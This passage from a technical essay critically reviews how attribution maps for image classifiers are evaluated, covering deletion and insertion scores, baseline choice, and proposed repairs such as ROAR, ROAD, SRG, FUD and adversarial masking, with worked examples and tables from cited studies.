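The larger problem is that each method is compared with the scores it would itself give with unlimited queries. This measures random error but can't detect a method that reliably gives the wrong answer. Occlusion reaches its final scores for the four-patch classifier after five queries, and it wrongly gives the cow a score of zero. For the exclusive-or classifier, more queries move HSIC's scores for A and B closer to zero and further from the truth.

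A score that doesn't depend on the method's own reference map is more informative. Novello and colleagues tracked the deletion score on 100 photographs and found that it varied less with the number of queries for HSIC than for Sobol or RISE. This supports using HSIC with few queries, to the extent that deletion measures faithfulness.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, for similar reasons. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which tested how well people can predict where vision models find their evidence, checked whether its results depended on using RISE by comparing RISE maps with HSIC maps. The highest point of each HSIC map usually fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map, with median scores between 0.889 and 0.949. But both methods compare the classifier's outputs when a patch is visible and when it is hidden, while the other patches vary at random. They would therefore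 agree on many photographs even where this comparison misses what the classifier responds to.

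## How the choice of baseline changes the ranking

Deletion and insertion scores, and the black-box methods they rank, depend on how a classifier responds to photographs with parts blacked out, grayed out or blurred. Few such pictures, if any, appear in the classifier's training data. The class probability may therefore fall because the photograph has lost evidence for the class or because it no longer resembles what the classifier was trained on, and a deletion curve does not separate the two effects.

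Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a model's output on them depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. But readers expect an attribution map to reflect what the model has learned.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* provides some evidence that the strangeness of masked images matters. It compared six attribution methods with a control that masks pixels at random. Three of the methods mask isolated pixels, much as the control does, and the other three mask solid areas. The isolated masked pixels themselves lowered the classifier's performance, in addition to the effect of losing what those pixels showed. This supports the suspicion that random removal did so well on EfficientNet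 in the Sobol comparison because it speckles the whole image.

One precaution is to stop masking early. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15% of the pixels, because each additional step takes the image further from the training data. How a method orders the other 85% then has no effect on its score.

### Two pixels and two rankings

Strangeness is not the only problem. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the model's output is

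f = x₁ + 3x₂

For the image x = (0.9, 0.4), the output is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. With a black baseline, hiding pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.9 and hiding pixel 2 lowers it by 1.2, so pixel 2 should be ranked first. With a gray baseline of 0.5, hiding pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.4. Hiding pixel 2 raises it by 0.3, because the pixel is darker than the gray that replaces it, so pixel 1 should be ranked first.

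In any linear model, replacing pixel i with the value b lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. The best deletion order removes the pixels with the largest such drop first. In this example the two drops are equal at b = 0.15, so a darker baseline puts pixel 2 first and a lighter one puts pixel 1 first. The deletion scores, where lower is better, are as follows:

| Order of removal | Black baseline | Gray baseline |
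|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | 0.975 | 2.225 |
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | 1.125 | 1.875 |

Under each baseline, the pixel order that scores best on deletion also scores best on insertion. The map that is best with black is therefore worst with gray on both scores, although the model and the image are the same. Unusual inputs can't explain this reversal, because a linear model applies the same weights to every input. The ranking changes because each pixel's contribution is measured relative to the baseline. Pixel 2 contributes more to the output than pixel 1 does when compared with black, but it lowers the output when compared with gray.

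Other kinds of data have the same problem. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting blood sugar to 0 is meant to mark the measurement as missing, but the model treats it as a fatal reading.

### Eleven baselines for one network

Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much this matters for real networks in *Back to the Baseline*, which they dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 validation photographs, and recomputed the scores with different baselines. There were eleven in all:

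- five plain colours: zero, the average and the median colour of the dataset, the photograph's own average colour, and a random colour
- two kinds of noise, one uniform between 0 and 1 and one from a normal distribution
- two ways of shuffling the pixels, across the whole image or only locally
- two ways of scrambling the image's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves: one permutes the strengths of the waves and the other their positions

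The deletion ranking changed so much between baselines that Picard and colleagues call the score unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking, which they tested on 14,000 explanations, was much more stable. They repeated the test with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion was slightly unstable.

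Applying 15 methods to 2,000 photographs would give 30,000 explanations, not 14,000. Perhaps each method explained only some of the photographs. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

A change in rank can also exaggerate a small change in scores. On ResNet50V2, the total Sobol index and RISE were almost level on deletion, so a slightly different fill could easily reverse their order, but RISE was far ahead on insertion. If such gaps are typical, insertion rankings will be more stable simply because the methods are further apart. Fel and Cadène, who co-wrote *Back to the Baseline*, had judged their own Sobol method mainly by deletion, so the result also weakens the evidence for that method.

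Combining the two scores may not stop the ranking from depending on the baseline. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reported consistent rankings over 40 fills with such a combination, but Picard and colleagues found that the combined score still changed with the baseline.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows a different effect in medical images. It evaluates seven white-box methods on 116 test scans, using a vision transformer trained to sort breast MRI scans into three classes. The table gives deletion scores for the two best methods and for a random order. "Black" is a value ten standard deviations below the average, far darker than anything in the test scans, and "white" is equally far above it. Attention masking leaves patches out of the network's computation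 instead of painting over them.

| Fill | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The same two methods take the top two places under every fill, and their confidence intervals always overlap, so the changes of first place may be chance. These results support a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. The two methods' lead over a random order does change, from 0.176 with attention masking to only 0.009 with black. An even guess among three classes gives 0.333, so scores around 0.35 suggest that black patches ruin the prediction almost at once, whichever patches are replaced first, and that we can learn very little about the maps from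 a test with that fill.

They also write that methods perform much like random masking under fixed fills in general. This is true of black, but the two best methods are clearly better than random when the fill is the darkest value in the scan, so an extreme fill seems to be worse than a dark one.

### How unusual the test images are

To find out how much of each score comes from strange images, Picard and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour measure. They compare images by their features, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. If h(z) stands for the features of a test image z, and the training images are x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

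strangeness(z) = the smallest distance between h(z) and any h(xⱼ)

A large value means no training image produced similar features. Measuring the distance between features rather than pixels makes sense because the question is whether the image is unusual for this network. This requires access to the network's internals, so someone with only an API can't check a baseline this way.

Picard and colleagues then looked at the steps over which each curve accumulates 80% of its area. For insertion, these steps consist mostly of images far from the training data. For deletion, the steps are fewer and the images are closer to the training data. They conclude that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, and that its stable ranking is therefore misleading. In their view, insertion starts from a very strange image and gives the best score to whichever method gets the network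 out of that state in the fewest steps, largely regardless of the fill.

They appear to have chosen the 80% as a cut-off rather than measured it. The shape of the curves also explains part of the contrast. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of its area comes from the first steps, when the photograph is nearly intact. A good insertion curve rises early and stays high, so its area is spread over almost all the steps. The four-patch classifier shows this without any strange images. For the order A, B, C, D, the first two of the four steps contribute 83% of the deletion area, while it takes about 3.4 steps to accumulate 80% of the insertion area.

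The area under a deletion curve also doesn't show which images decide the ranking. All deletion curves start from the same photograph, so that part of the area is the same for every method. The orders A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D score 0.45 and 0.55 on deletion, and the whole difference comes from one image with half of its patches removed. Most of a deletion score can therefore come from nearly normal images even when the ranking depends on how the network handles badly damaged ones. The finding is still a good reason to distrust insertion, but it gives less support for trusting deletion.

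### What the linear-model proofs establish

*Back to the Baseline* also proves that the best method depends on the baseline, even for linear models with any number of pixels. Its first proposition is that, with a baseline of zero, four methods achieve the best possible deletion score: occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and Gradient-Input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. All four rank the pixels by wᵢxᵢ, the amount the output loses when pixel i becomes zero. For the two-pixel image, occlusion gives the pixels scores of 0.9 and 1.2, and RISE gives them 1.5 and 1.65 if it shows each pixel half of the time, so both rank pixel 2 first.

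The second proposition replaces the zero baseline with one that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each pixel that the map ranks highly. The paper states that the best methods are then Saliency, which uses the gradient wᵢ as the score, and SmoothGrad, which gives the same result in a linear model. Both rank the pixel with the largest weight first.

This is the wrong way round. Noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to pixel i raises the expected output by wᵢ/2. If there are d pixels, the one that changes at step i stays changed in d − i + 1 images, counting the current one. The expected sum of the outputs is then

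constant + ½ · Σᵢ (d − i + 1) · (weight of the pixel changed at step i)

The pixels deleted first count the most times in the sum, so deleting the pixels with the smallest weights first keeps the sum lowest. Deleting those with the largest weights first gives the highest sum, which is the worst deletion score.

In the two-pixel example, noise raises the expected output by 0.5 for pixel 1 and by 1.5 for pixel 2. Saliency's order, pixel 2 first, has an expected deletion score of 3.35, compared with 2.85 for the opposite order. The published proof for the zero baseline has the same plus sign in front of the sum, where the removed terms should be subtracted, but its conclusion is correct.

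The noise proposition would hold if the added noise were negative on average. With noise centred on zero, every order would have the same expected score. The proposition also doesn't apply to the experiments, because the paper's list of baselines defines uniform noise as replacing the pixel, not adding to it. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with noise has the same expected effect as replacing it with a gray of 0.5, so it puts pixel 1 first.

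The error doesn't affect the broader claim that the ranking depends on the baseline. Black and gray baselines already give opposite rankings in the two-pixel example, and the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − b) shows why. But because of the error, the paper gives no good theoretical reason to expect Saliency or SmoothGrad to do well under noise.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues suggest that a good baseline should remove the information in the hidden region and keep the image close to the training data. They measured removal by the drop in the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts to probabilities. None of the ordinary baselines did well on both criteria. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the image furthest from the training data.

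*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that, in LIME-style tests, filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with one colour, whether black, white or pink. The average colour hid even less when the superpixels were smaller, because a small patch looks much like its average. Generated content can also leave the evidence in place, for example by putting snow back into a snowy background.

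Many common baselines contain features that the network treats as evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images containing only a baseline, the network assigned high probabilities to particular classes for some of them. An insertion curve that starts from such an image is therefore affected by class evidence from the baseline itself.

Part of the trade-off may come from how removal was measured. An image may produce low logits because it is unusual, even if the information is still there. This is the original objection to deletion, and it also applies to this measure.

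Their own baseline comes from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it produces a chosen response inside a network. They proceed in three steps:

1. Fix the strengths of the image's waves at the average for the dataset, so that the result has some of the texture of a photograph.
2. Adjust only the positions of the waves (the phases), using the network's gradients.
3. Continue until the features just before the last layer are as close to zero as possible.

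If the features were exactly zero, the last layer would receive no information about the image and would output only fixed constants. The resulting baseline image depends on the network but not on the photograph being tested. Picard and colleagues made such baselines for nine networks, and the baselines looked very different from one another. On ResNet50, the new baseline removed information more efficiently than the ordinary ones while staying closer to the training data.

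This result is partly expected, because the procedure optimises almost the same quantities that the comparison measures. Setting the features to zero directly lowers the logits and makes the strangeness of the complete baseline image equal to the length of the shortest training feature vector, which need not be small. The result is mainly useful for partly replaced photographs, because nothing guarantees that a mixture of photograph and baseline will behave well.

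The baseline also has practical limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. The optimisation needs gradients, so a user who can only query the model can't run it. Each network also gets a different baseline, which complicates comparisons between networks. A better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is more accurate.

### Explaining with the evaluator's baseline

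A black-box method has an advantage if it makes its maps with the same baseline as the metric. In the two-pixel example, occlusion with black ranks pixel 2 first. This map gets the best possible deletion score, 0.975, when the evaluator also uses black, but the worst possible score, 2.225, when the evaluator uses gray. Occlusion with gray gets the best score when the evaluator uses gray and the worst when it uses black. When the baselines match, occlusion has already measured the same drops that the evaluator measures.

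Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this on 1,000 photographs with Integrated Gradients, which also compares the image with a baseline. A blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They wondered whether a noise baseline would do better when the test replaced pixels with noise, but left that experiment to others.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) reports scores for SAMP, a white-box method that uses two baselines, with different baseline pairs. The evaluation followed the RISE code, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. When SAMP also used black and blur as its own baselines, it scored 0.218 on deletion and 1.130 on insertion. Scores can exceed 1 because they use logits divided by the original logit. Three other pairs, all including black, scored between 0.254 and 0.272 on deletion and between 0.681 and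 0.779 on insertion. The choice of pair only marginally affected how the maps looked, despite the large difference in insertion scores.

*BEE* (2024) exploits this dependence by choosing a baseline for each photograph. It draws eight baselines from a learned mixture of noise, blur, constants and training data, makes a map from each, and keeps the map that scores best on the chosen metric. On ResNet101 it scored 0.104 on deletion, against 0.132 for the best competitor, and 0.517 on insertion, against 0.481. Uniform noise produced the best deletion map in 51% of cases but the best insertion map in only 26%, while normally distributed noise most often produced the best insertion map, in 41% of cases.

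These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because *BEE* uses the same metric to produce its explanations that is later used to evaluate them. The explanation may change when the user chooses a different metric, even though the network reaches its prediction in only one way. The results also complicate the simple account of matching, since a constant baseline was best for deletion in only 4% of cases even though the standard test fills with black. But *BEE* applies its baselines to the network's internal layers, where a constant isn't equivalent to a black pixel.

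In black-box attribution, the match between a method's baseline and the metric's affects the oldest comparisons. RISE and the deletion algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues both set hidden pixels to 0, so they probably shared a fill. LIME fills hidden regions with gray, which may have put it at a disadvantage if 0 stood for black rather than the average colour. Saliency has no baseline to match. Some of the evidence that region-hiding methods are more faithful than gradient methods may therefore show only that the metric also hides regions.

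### The case for a fixed baseline

A deletion score is still meaningful if the evaluator states the baseline. With a black baseline, it measures how quickly the network's output falls as regions are blacked out in a given order, whether or not the network saw black patches in training. Sometimes this is exactly what the user needs to know. For example, an engineer worried about dead pixels in a camera should test with black, because that is what the network will receive.

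Every baseline assumes something about what it means for part of an image to be missing. Stating that assumption at least lets readers judge whether it suits their purpose. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients also queries the network with interpolated images unlike the training data, so an objection to such images applies to many explanations as much as to the tests.

*BEE* reports some evidence that conclusions can survive a change of fill, finding the same trends when the metrics used other fills instead of black. This doesn't contradict the instability that Picard and colleagues found, because the trends may hold mainly for large differences, and a method that searches against the metric could adapt to each new fill.

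Still, a definite answer about black patches is much narrower than a claim that one method is more faithful than another. With eleven baselines to choose from, a developer may well find one that favours a new method, and Picard and colleagues warn about this manipulation. Evaluators therefore have to declare the baseline's pixel value, and the fill each method used to make its maps, before they see the results. The fairest comparison would give every black-box method the evaluator's fill, then repeat the whole test with another fill.

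## Attempts to repair the metrics

Declaring the fill in advance makes a comparison more honest, but the scores still depend on the fill. Since 2018, researchers have tried to reduce this dependence, mostly by changing the classifier or the way they fill the gaps. Others test maps using more than the output curve.

### Retraining the classifier

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2018 so that classifiers would be tested on the same kind of masked images they were trained on. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels of every image with a fixed value, trains a new classifier on the modified images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution map.

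The main objection is that ROAR tests a new classifier, while the map explains the original. In the four-patch example, if ROAR removes both parts of the cow (A and B), the new classifier may learn to rely heavily on grass, or on the sky if cows in the training photographs tend to stand under blue skies. Accuracy then falls only a little, although A and B supplied most of the original classifier's output. ROAR therefore measures how well the remaining pixels predict the label, whether or not the original classifier used them.

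Retraining also lets the classifier learn from the shape of the mask. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a cow, removing them leaves a flat silhouette that the new classifier can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the map gets a bad score because it outlined the cow precisely.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation because each combination of method and fraction of pixels removed needs its own classifier. Comparing eleven methods at nine fractions takes 99 training runs, before any repeats.

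### Filling gaps from their surroundings

In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which addresses the leak through the mask's shape by making the gaps hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, adapted this fill to brain recordings, sound and images. They weight each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12.

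When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's value depends on the other's, so the program solves all the equations together. Apart from the noise, every filled value lies between the darkest and the brightest pixel around the gap. The fill can't contain a new edge or texture, and it has no sharp outline. The method solves one set of linear equations per masked image and needs no training, and the evaluator can test the original classifier.

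However, ROAD's fill may leave evidence in place. If a map selects scattered pixels on a cow's flank for removal, ROAD fills each gap with the colours next to it and restores most of the flank. If a map selects the same number of pixels in one block, the fill is a smooth patch with no detail. ROAD can therefore remove much less information for a scattered map than for a compact one. Hsieh and colleagues make the general point that interpolation may retain information about the class.

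### Subtracting one curve from the other

Bluecher and colleagues changed the score instead of the fill. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the insertion score minus the deletion score, both computed with the same fill. Anyone who already computes both scores only has to subtract them.

A random ranking has an expected SRG of 0 with any fill, which gives the metric a useful zero point. If a fill lowers every output by the same amount, the subtraction also cancels that shift.

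Bluecher and colleagues reported consistent rankings for six attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* used 12 methods, 10 fills and 14,000 explanations on ResNet50 in its appendix, and found that the SRG ranking still changed with the fill. The paper suggests that the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

According to the appendix, SRG is as unstable as deletion and insertion, which is odd because insertion rankings were fairly stable in the same paper. The appendix also gives no figure for how well the SRG rankings agree, so it's hard to tell whether the changes are large or only swaps between methods with similar scores.

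Subtraction can't remove the dependence on the fill in general. For the two-pixel model f = x₁ + 3x₂, the order that starts with pixel 2 has an SRG of 0.15 with a black fill and −0.35 with a gray fill. The opposite order has −0.15 and 0.35, so the better order still changes with the fill.

### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, use a generative model to make the masked images look more like ordinary photographs. Their method, FUD, relies on a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The procedure is as follows:

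1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and replace the others with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove some of the noise, then copy the kept pixels back in. Repeat this for most of the steps.
3. During about the last 5% of the steps, also use the classifier's gradient to steer the new content away from the class being explained.
4. Record the classifier's confidence in that class, and repeat with fewer pixels kept.

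A higher average confidence means a better map, as with insertion. Step 3 is included because an ordinary generator may add evidence for the class, for example by replacing a husky with more of the snow that the classifier relies on. Steering works only late in the process because the classifier's gradient gives little useful information while the image is still mostly noise.

Zhu and colleagues checked the test images with an out-of-distribution detector. The table gives the detector's AUROC, which is 1 if it always separates the test images from ordinary photographs and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

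| Test images from | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | 0.769 | 0.668 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD does best, but ROAD achieves almost 90% of FUD's improvement on ResNet50 without a diffusion model. On the transformer, the protocol in the third row, which stops at 15% of the pixels, does nearly as well as FUD. The detector uses only the classifier's logits, so an image may pass because it still contains evidence for the class.

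Some results suggest that FUD leaves evidence in place. Zhu and colleagues describe its images as almost indistinguishable from the originals when it keeps at least half of the pixels. In one test, they removed half of the pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients, and the filled-in images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels, which is a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range. They count closeness to the original as a strength, but a fill that restored the photograph perfectly would get the best possible quality score without removing any evidence.

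FUD's use of a diffusion model probably helps scattered maps, as with ROAD, because the model can easily fill in single pixels from their neighbours. Integrated Gradients, whose maps look much like noise, ranks seventh of eleven methods on insertion but third on FUD. It may rank higher on FUD because the diffusion model fills in the missing pixels well.

FUD also produces smoother curves. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet50, it raises Kendall's τ, which is 1 when confidence falls at every step, from 0.22 to 0.69. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of reliability, but smoothness is a poor test of a metric because confidence never rises for any ranking of the four patches.

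The smoothness of the FUD curves and the deletion curves may be hard to compare, because the two may remove pixels in opposite orders. The paper's method section describes removing the least important pixels first, while its smoothness test refers to removing the important ones.

With 100 diffusion steps, FUD takes about four seconds per map. Scoring eleven methods on 1,000 photographs would take a little over 12 hours, whereas painting pixels black takes almost no time. Step 3 also requires the classifier's gradients, so FUD can't run through an ordinary API.

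### Copying pixels from an adversarial image

AIM (adversarial information masking), by Hsieh and colleagues, masks a pixel by replacing it with its counterpart from an adversarial copy of the photograph, rather than by hiding it. The copy has small changes across the whole image that make the classifier fail. The program makes these changes in ten steps, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and keeps the total change within a limit. Hsieh and colleagues set that limit so that the complete adversarial image reduces accuracy to about chance.

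This adds little computation, since the same copy is used for every masked version of the photograph. But making the copy requires gradients, and so does FUD.

They compared this fill with zeros and with their version of ROAD on three convolutional networks and three image collections (pets, ImageNet and brain scans), masking up to half of each image. The table gives two scores, both better when higher. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy when the top-ranked pixels are masked first, as a share of the fall when everything is masked. "Gap" is the difference in accuracy between masking the lowest-ranked pixels first and masking the top-ranked pixels first, on the same scale, and is similar to SRG.

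| Map | Adversarial: loss, gap | Interpolated: loss, gap | Zeros: loss, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724, 0.533 | 0.800, 0.596 | 0.762, 0.555 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.728, 0.538 | 0.798, 0.581 | 0.758, 0.536 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.672, 0.396 | 0.702, 0.430 | 0.843, 0.394 |
| Plain gradient | 0.667, 0.362 | 0.713, 0.426 | 0.826, 0.314 |
| Random | 0.527, 0.000 | 0.535, 0.022 | 0.763, −0.001 |

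When deleted pixels are filled with zeros, Grad-CAM's loss is no better than a random map's, and the gradient methods do better. With either of the other fills, Grad-CAM does much better than a random map, and the gradient methods do worse than Grad-CAM. Scattered black pixels again seem to disrupt the classifier regardless of what they cover, an effect Grad-CAM avoids by deleting solid areas. This is the best evidence in the study that zeros distort the deletion curve.

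The gap is much less sensitive to the fill. Across all eight methods that Hsieh and colleagues tested on images, the ranking by loss with zeros correlates at −0.64 with the ranking by loss under AIM, while the two rankings by gap correlate at 0.90. This supports the idea behind SRG, at least for telling groups of methods apart. Within the Grad-CAM family, however, the differences are tiny and the order changes.

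The strongest objection to AIM is that changing a pixel adversarially doesn't remove it. The cow is still visible after its pixels change slightly, so AIM finds where the classifier is easiest to disturb, which may not be where the evidence for its prediction is. In the two-pixel model, changing a pixel by a small amount e in the harmful direction lowers the output by e for pixel 1 and 3e for pixel 2, so AIM ranks the pixels by their weights, as a gradient map does. AIM avoids the choice between black and gray because it measures sensitivity to small changes instead of the effect of removing pixels.

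### What a random map can check

Hsieh and colleagues use random maps to test the fills. A random map contains no information, so they expect its gap to be zero and treat a larger gap as bias from the fill. They state in the abstract that AIM reduces this bias compared with both alternatives. On images, however, zeros pass the test as well as AIM does, and only interpolation has a visible gap (0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.033).

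The test can't really detect bias from the fill, because a random map's expected gap is zero, as with SRG, for any fill that treats both ends of the ranking alike, however badly the fill distorts the classifier's output. A gap that persists must come from chance or from some asymmetry elsewhere in the procedure. When time windows in brain recordings were filled with zeros, the random gap was 0.126, which is a reason to check how the program chose the windows.

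The random map's loss is more informative, because a metric leaves little room to tell maps apart if a random map scores close to the best one. With zeros, the random map scores 0.763, meaning it removes about three quarters of the accuracy that can be lost, and the best map scores only 0.843. With AIM, the random map scores 0.527 and the best map 0.728. FUD's published results don't include a random ranking, so it's unclear how much of a FUD score comes from the map.

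Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two masking orders rank the explanation methods alike. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 settings, but 25 of those 30 used sound or brain recordings. It led in five of the nine image settings. On ImageNet, interpolation had higher correlations than AIM on all three networks (0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61), and masking with zeros gave negative correlations.

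The two orders may not need to agree, since no ranking of the four patches is best for both deletion and insertion. A strongly negative correlation suggests something is wrong, but a perfect positive one would also be suspicious in a network with a lot of redundant evidence.

### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build images in which the right location is known. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended a test that combines four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic. Two photographs show the class being explained and the other two show other classes. The main score, called precision or Focus, is

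precision = positive scores on the two target photographs / all positive scores

A map that ignores the content gets 0.5 on average, because the target photographs fill half of the mosaic. The test masks nothing, so it needs no fill. Each mosaic needs one new map but no curve, and the full benchmark used 10,000 mosaics.

The test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in photographs with that label. This is reasonable for tabby cats and sports cars, and most methods had high precision on them with ResNet50. Fresz and colleagues found much lower precision for two breeds of Swiss mountain dog that look alike. The maps could still be faithful in this case, because the classifier may find evidence for one breed in a photograph of the other.

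Precision is also easy to exploit. A map that marks a single pixel in a target photograph gets a perfect score but explains almost nothing. A map that marks pasture would also score well if only the cow photographs contained pasture. The test avoids the fill, but its images are still out of distribution, because each mosaic is twice as wide and high as its four photographs and has seams that no training photograph contains.

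Some methods also give negative scores to parts that count against the class. For these, Fresz and colleagues add measures such as specificity, the negative share of the scores on the other two photographs. The measures often disagree. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, did well on precision but had a specificity near 0 because it rarely gives negative scores. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and Kernel SHAP for ImageNet, although no method had an average specificity above 0.6 on ResNet50. Integrated Gradients, which ranks highly under FUD, was mostly close to chance.

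Rao and colleagues made the correct answer more certain by changing the classifier to give a separate output for each photograph in the mosaic, so that information from one photograph couldn't affect the output for another. Any score outside the right photograph must then be an error. Like ROAR, though, this tests the map on a different classifier from the one people use. It also shows only whether the map highlights the right photograph, but an attribution map has to rank regions within a single photograph.

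### The same output by a different route

A classifier may give the right output for a masked image by relying on internal features that played little part when it processed the whole image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. The insertion curve rises if the classifier still labels a masked photograph of a cow correctly, whichever features it used.

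To find out whether this happens, they made maps by adjusting the masks directly, using gradients, until the insertion score was as high as possible. They then tested which internal features the score depended on:

1. Show the classifier the whole photograph and record its confidence.
2. In the last block before the output, switch off the channel (one of the block's feature maps) whose loss lowers the confidence most. Repeat until the confidence is less than half of its original value.
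3. Compute the insertion score again with the same channels switched off.
4. Divide the new score by the old one. The result is ρ, the share of the score that survives.

If the masked images use the same features as the whole photograph, ρ should be low. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet50.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
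| Optimised with a constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |

The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, and RISE kept 38%, when the channels that mattered most for the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the score for any method, so the selected channels do matter. The constrained version of the optimisation blocks changes to the masks that would push internal activations away from their values for the whole photograph.

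The optimised maps' deletion score, the worst in the comparison, is also a warning sign. The problem would not show up in SRG, because the maps' lead on insertion outweighs their poor deletion score. They have an SRG of 0.642, against 0.469 for the constrained version and 0.355 for RISE.

Part of the high ρ may come from a stronger class score rather than a new route through the network. Suppose the whole photograph gives "cow" a 95% probability, a logit lead of 3 in a two-class problem. Switching off the channels lowers the lead by 3.1, and the probability falls to 48%. If an optimised mask raises the lead to 6, the same loss of 3.1 still leaves a probability of 95%. ρ is then 0.95, even though the masked image used those channels exactly as much as the photograph did.

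In a second experiment, Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on a completely black image with a particular class as the target. On ResNet50 it succeeded for 97.1% of the classes without the constraint and 0.1% with it. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the masks must have created the pattern that the network recognised. An insertion score can therefore reward a map for adding a pattern that was not in the image.

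They also compared internal activations for masked and whole images. They write that the optimised maps have a lower cosine similarity than all the comparison methods, but in their own results Integrated Gradients is lower on both networks, at 0.485 against 0.592 on ResNet50. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to identify rerouting.

The diagnostics have other limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. There is no value of ρ above which a map counts as wrong, and switching off channels may put the network in an unnatural state. On DeiT-Small, a transformer, a version of the test that masks patches gave 0.453 for the optimised maps and 0.467 for AttnLRP, an ordinary white-box method, so it didn't distinguish the two. The diagnostics also require access to the network's internals, so a developer can run them on an open model before publishing a black-box method, but a user with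 only an API can't.

The published evidence for rerouting comes from maps optimised for insertion. RISE and Grad-CAM maps don't show it, so the finding casts doubt on methods that search for a high score more than on older comparisons.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test traits that nobody can observe directly. They distinguish reliability, which means that a test gives consistent results, from validity, which means that it measures the right thing. Fresz and colleagues, following earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, apply the first idea to attribution metrics. They treat each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and measure how well the judges agree with Krippendorff's α:

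α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. On ResNet50, the precision score reached an α of 0.88 for the cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet mosaics. On VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. If α is low, a few hundred photographs may not be enough to settle which method is better. Fresz and colleagues point out that a high α is not evidence that a metric is valid. For example, a metric that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an α of 1.

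Agreement between different metrics seems more promising, because they are unlikely to share every flaw. Zhu and colleagues publish scores for eleven white-box methods on five metrics, from which one can calculate rank correlations:

| | Deletion | Insertion | Sensitivity-n | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUD | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Deletion | | −0.05 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Insertion | | | −0.08 | 0.95 |
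| Sensitivity-n | | | | −0.11 |

Most pairs of metrics hardly agree, and with only eleven methods, even a correlation of 0.54 could be due to chance. The method ISA ranks first on insertion and infidelity but tenth on FUD. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD clarifies which methods are trustworthy, but the scores show only that FUD ranks the methods differently. They don't show whether FUD or insertion is the better metric.

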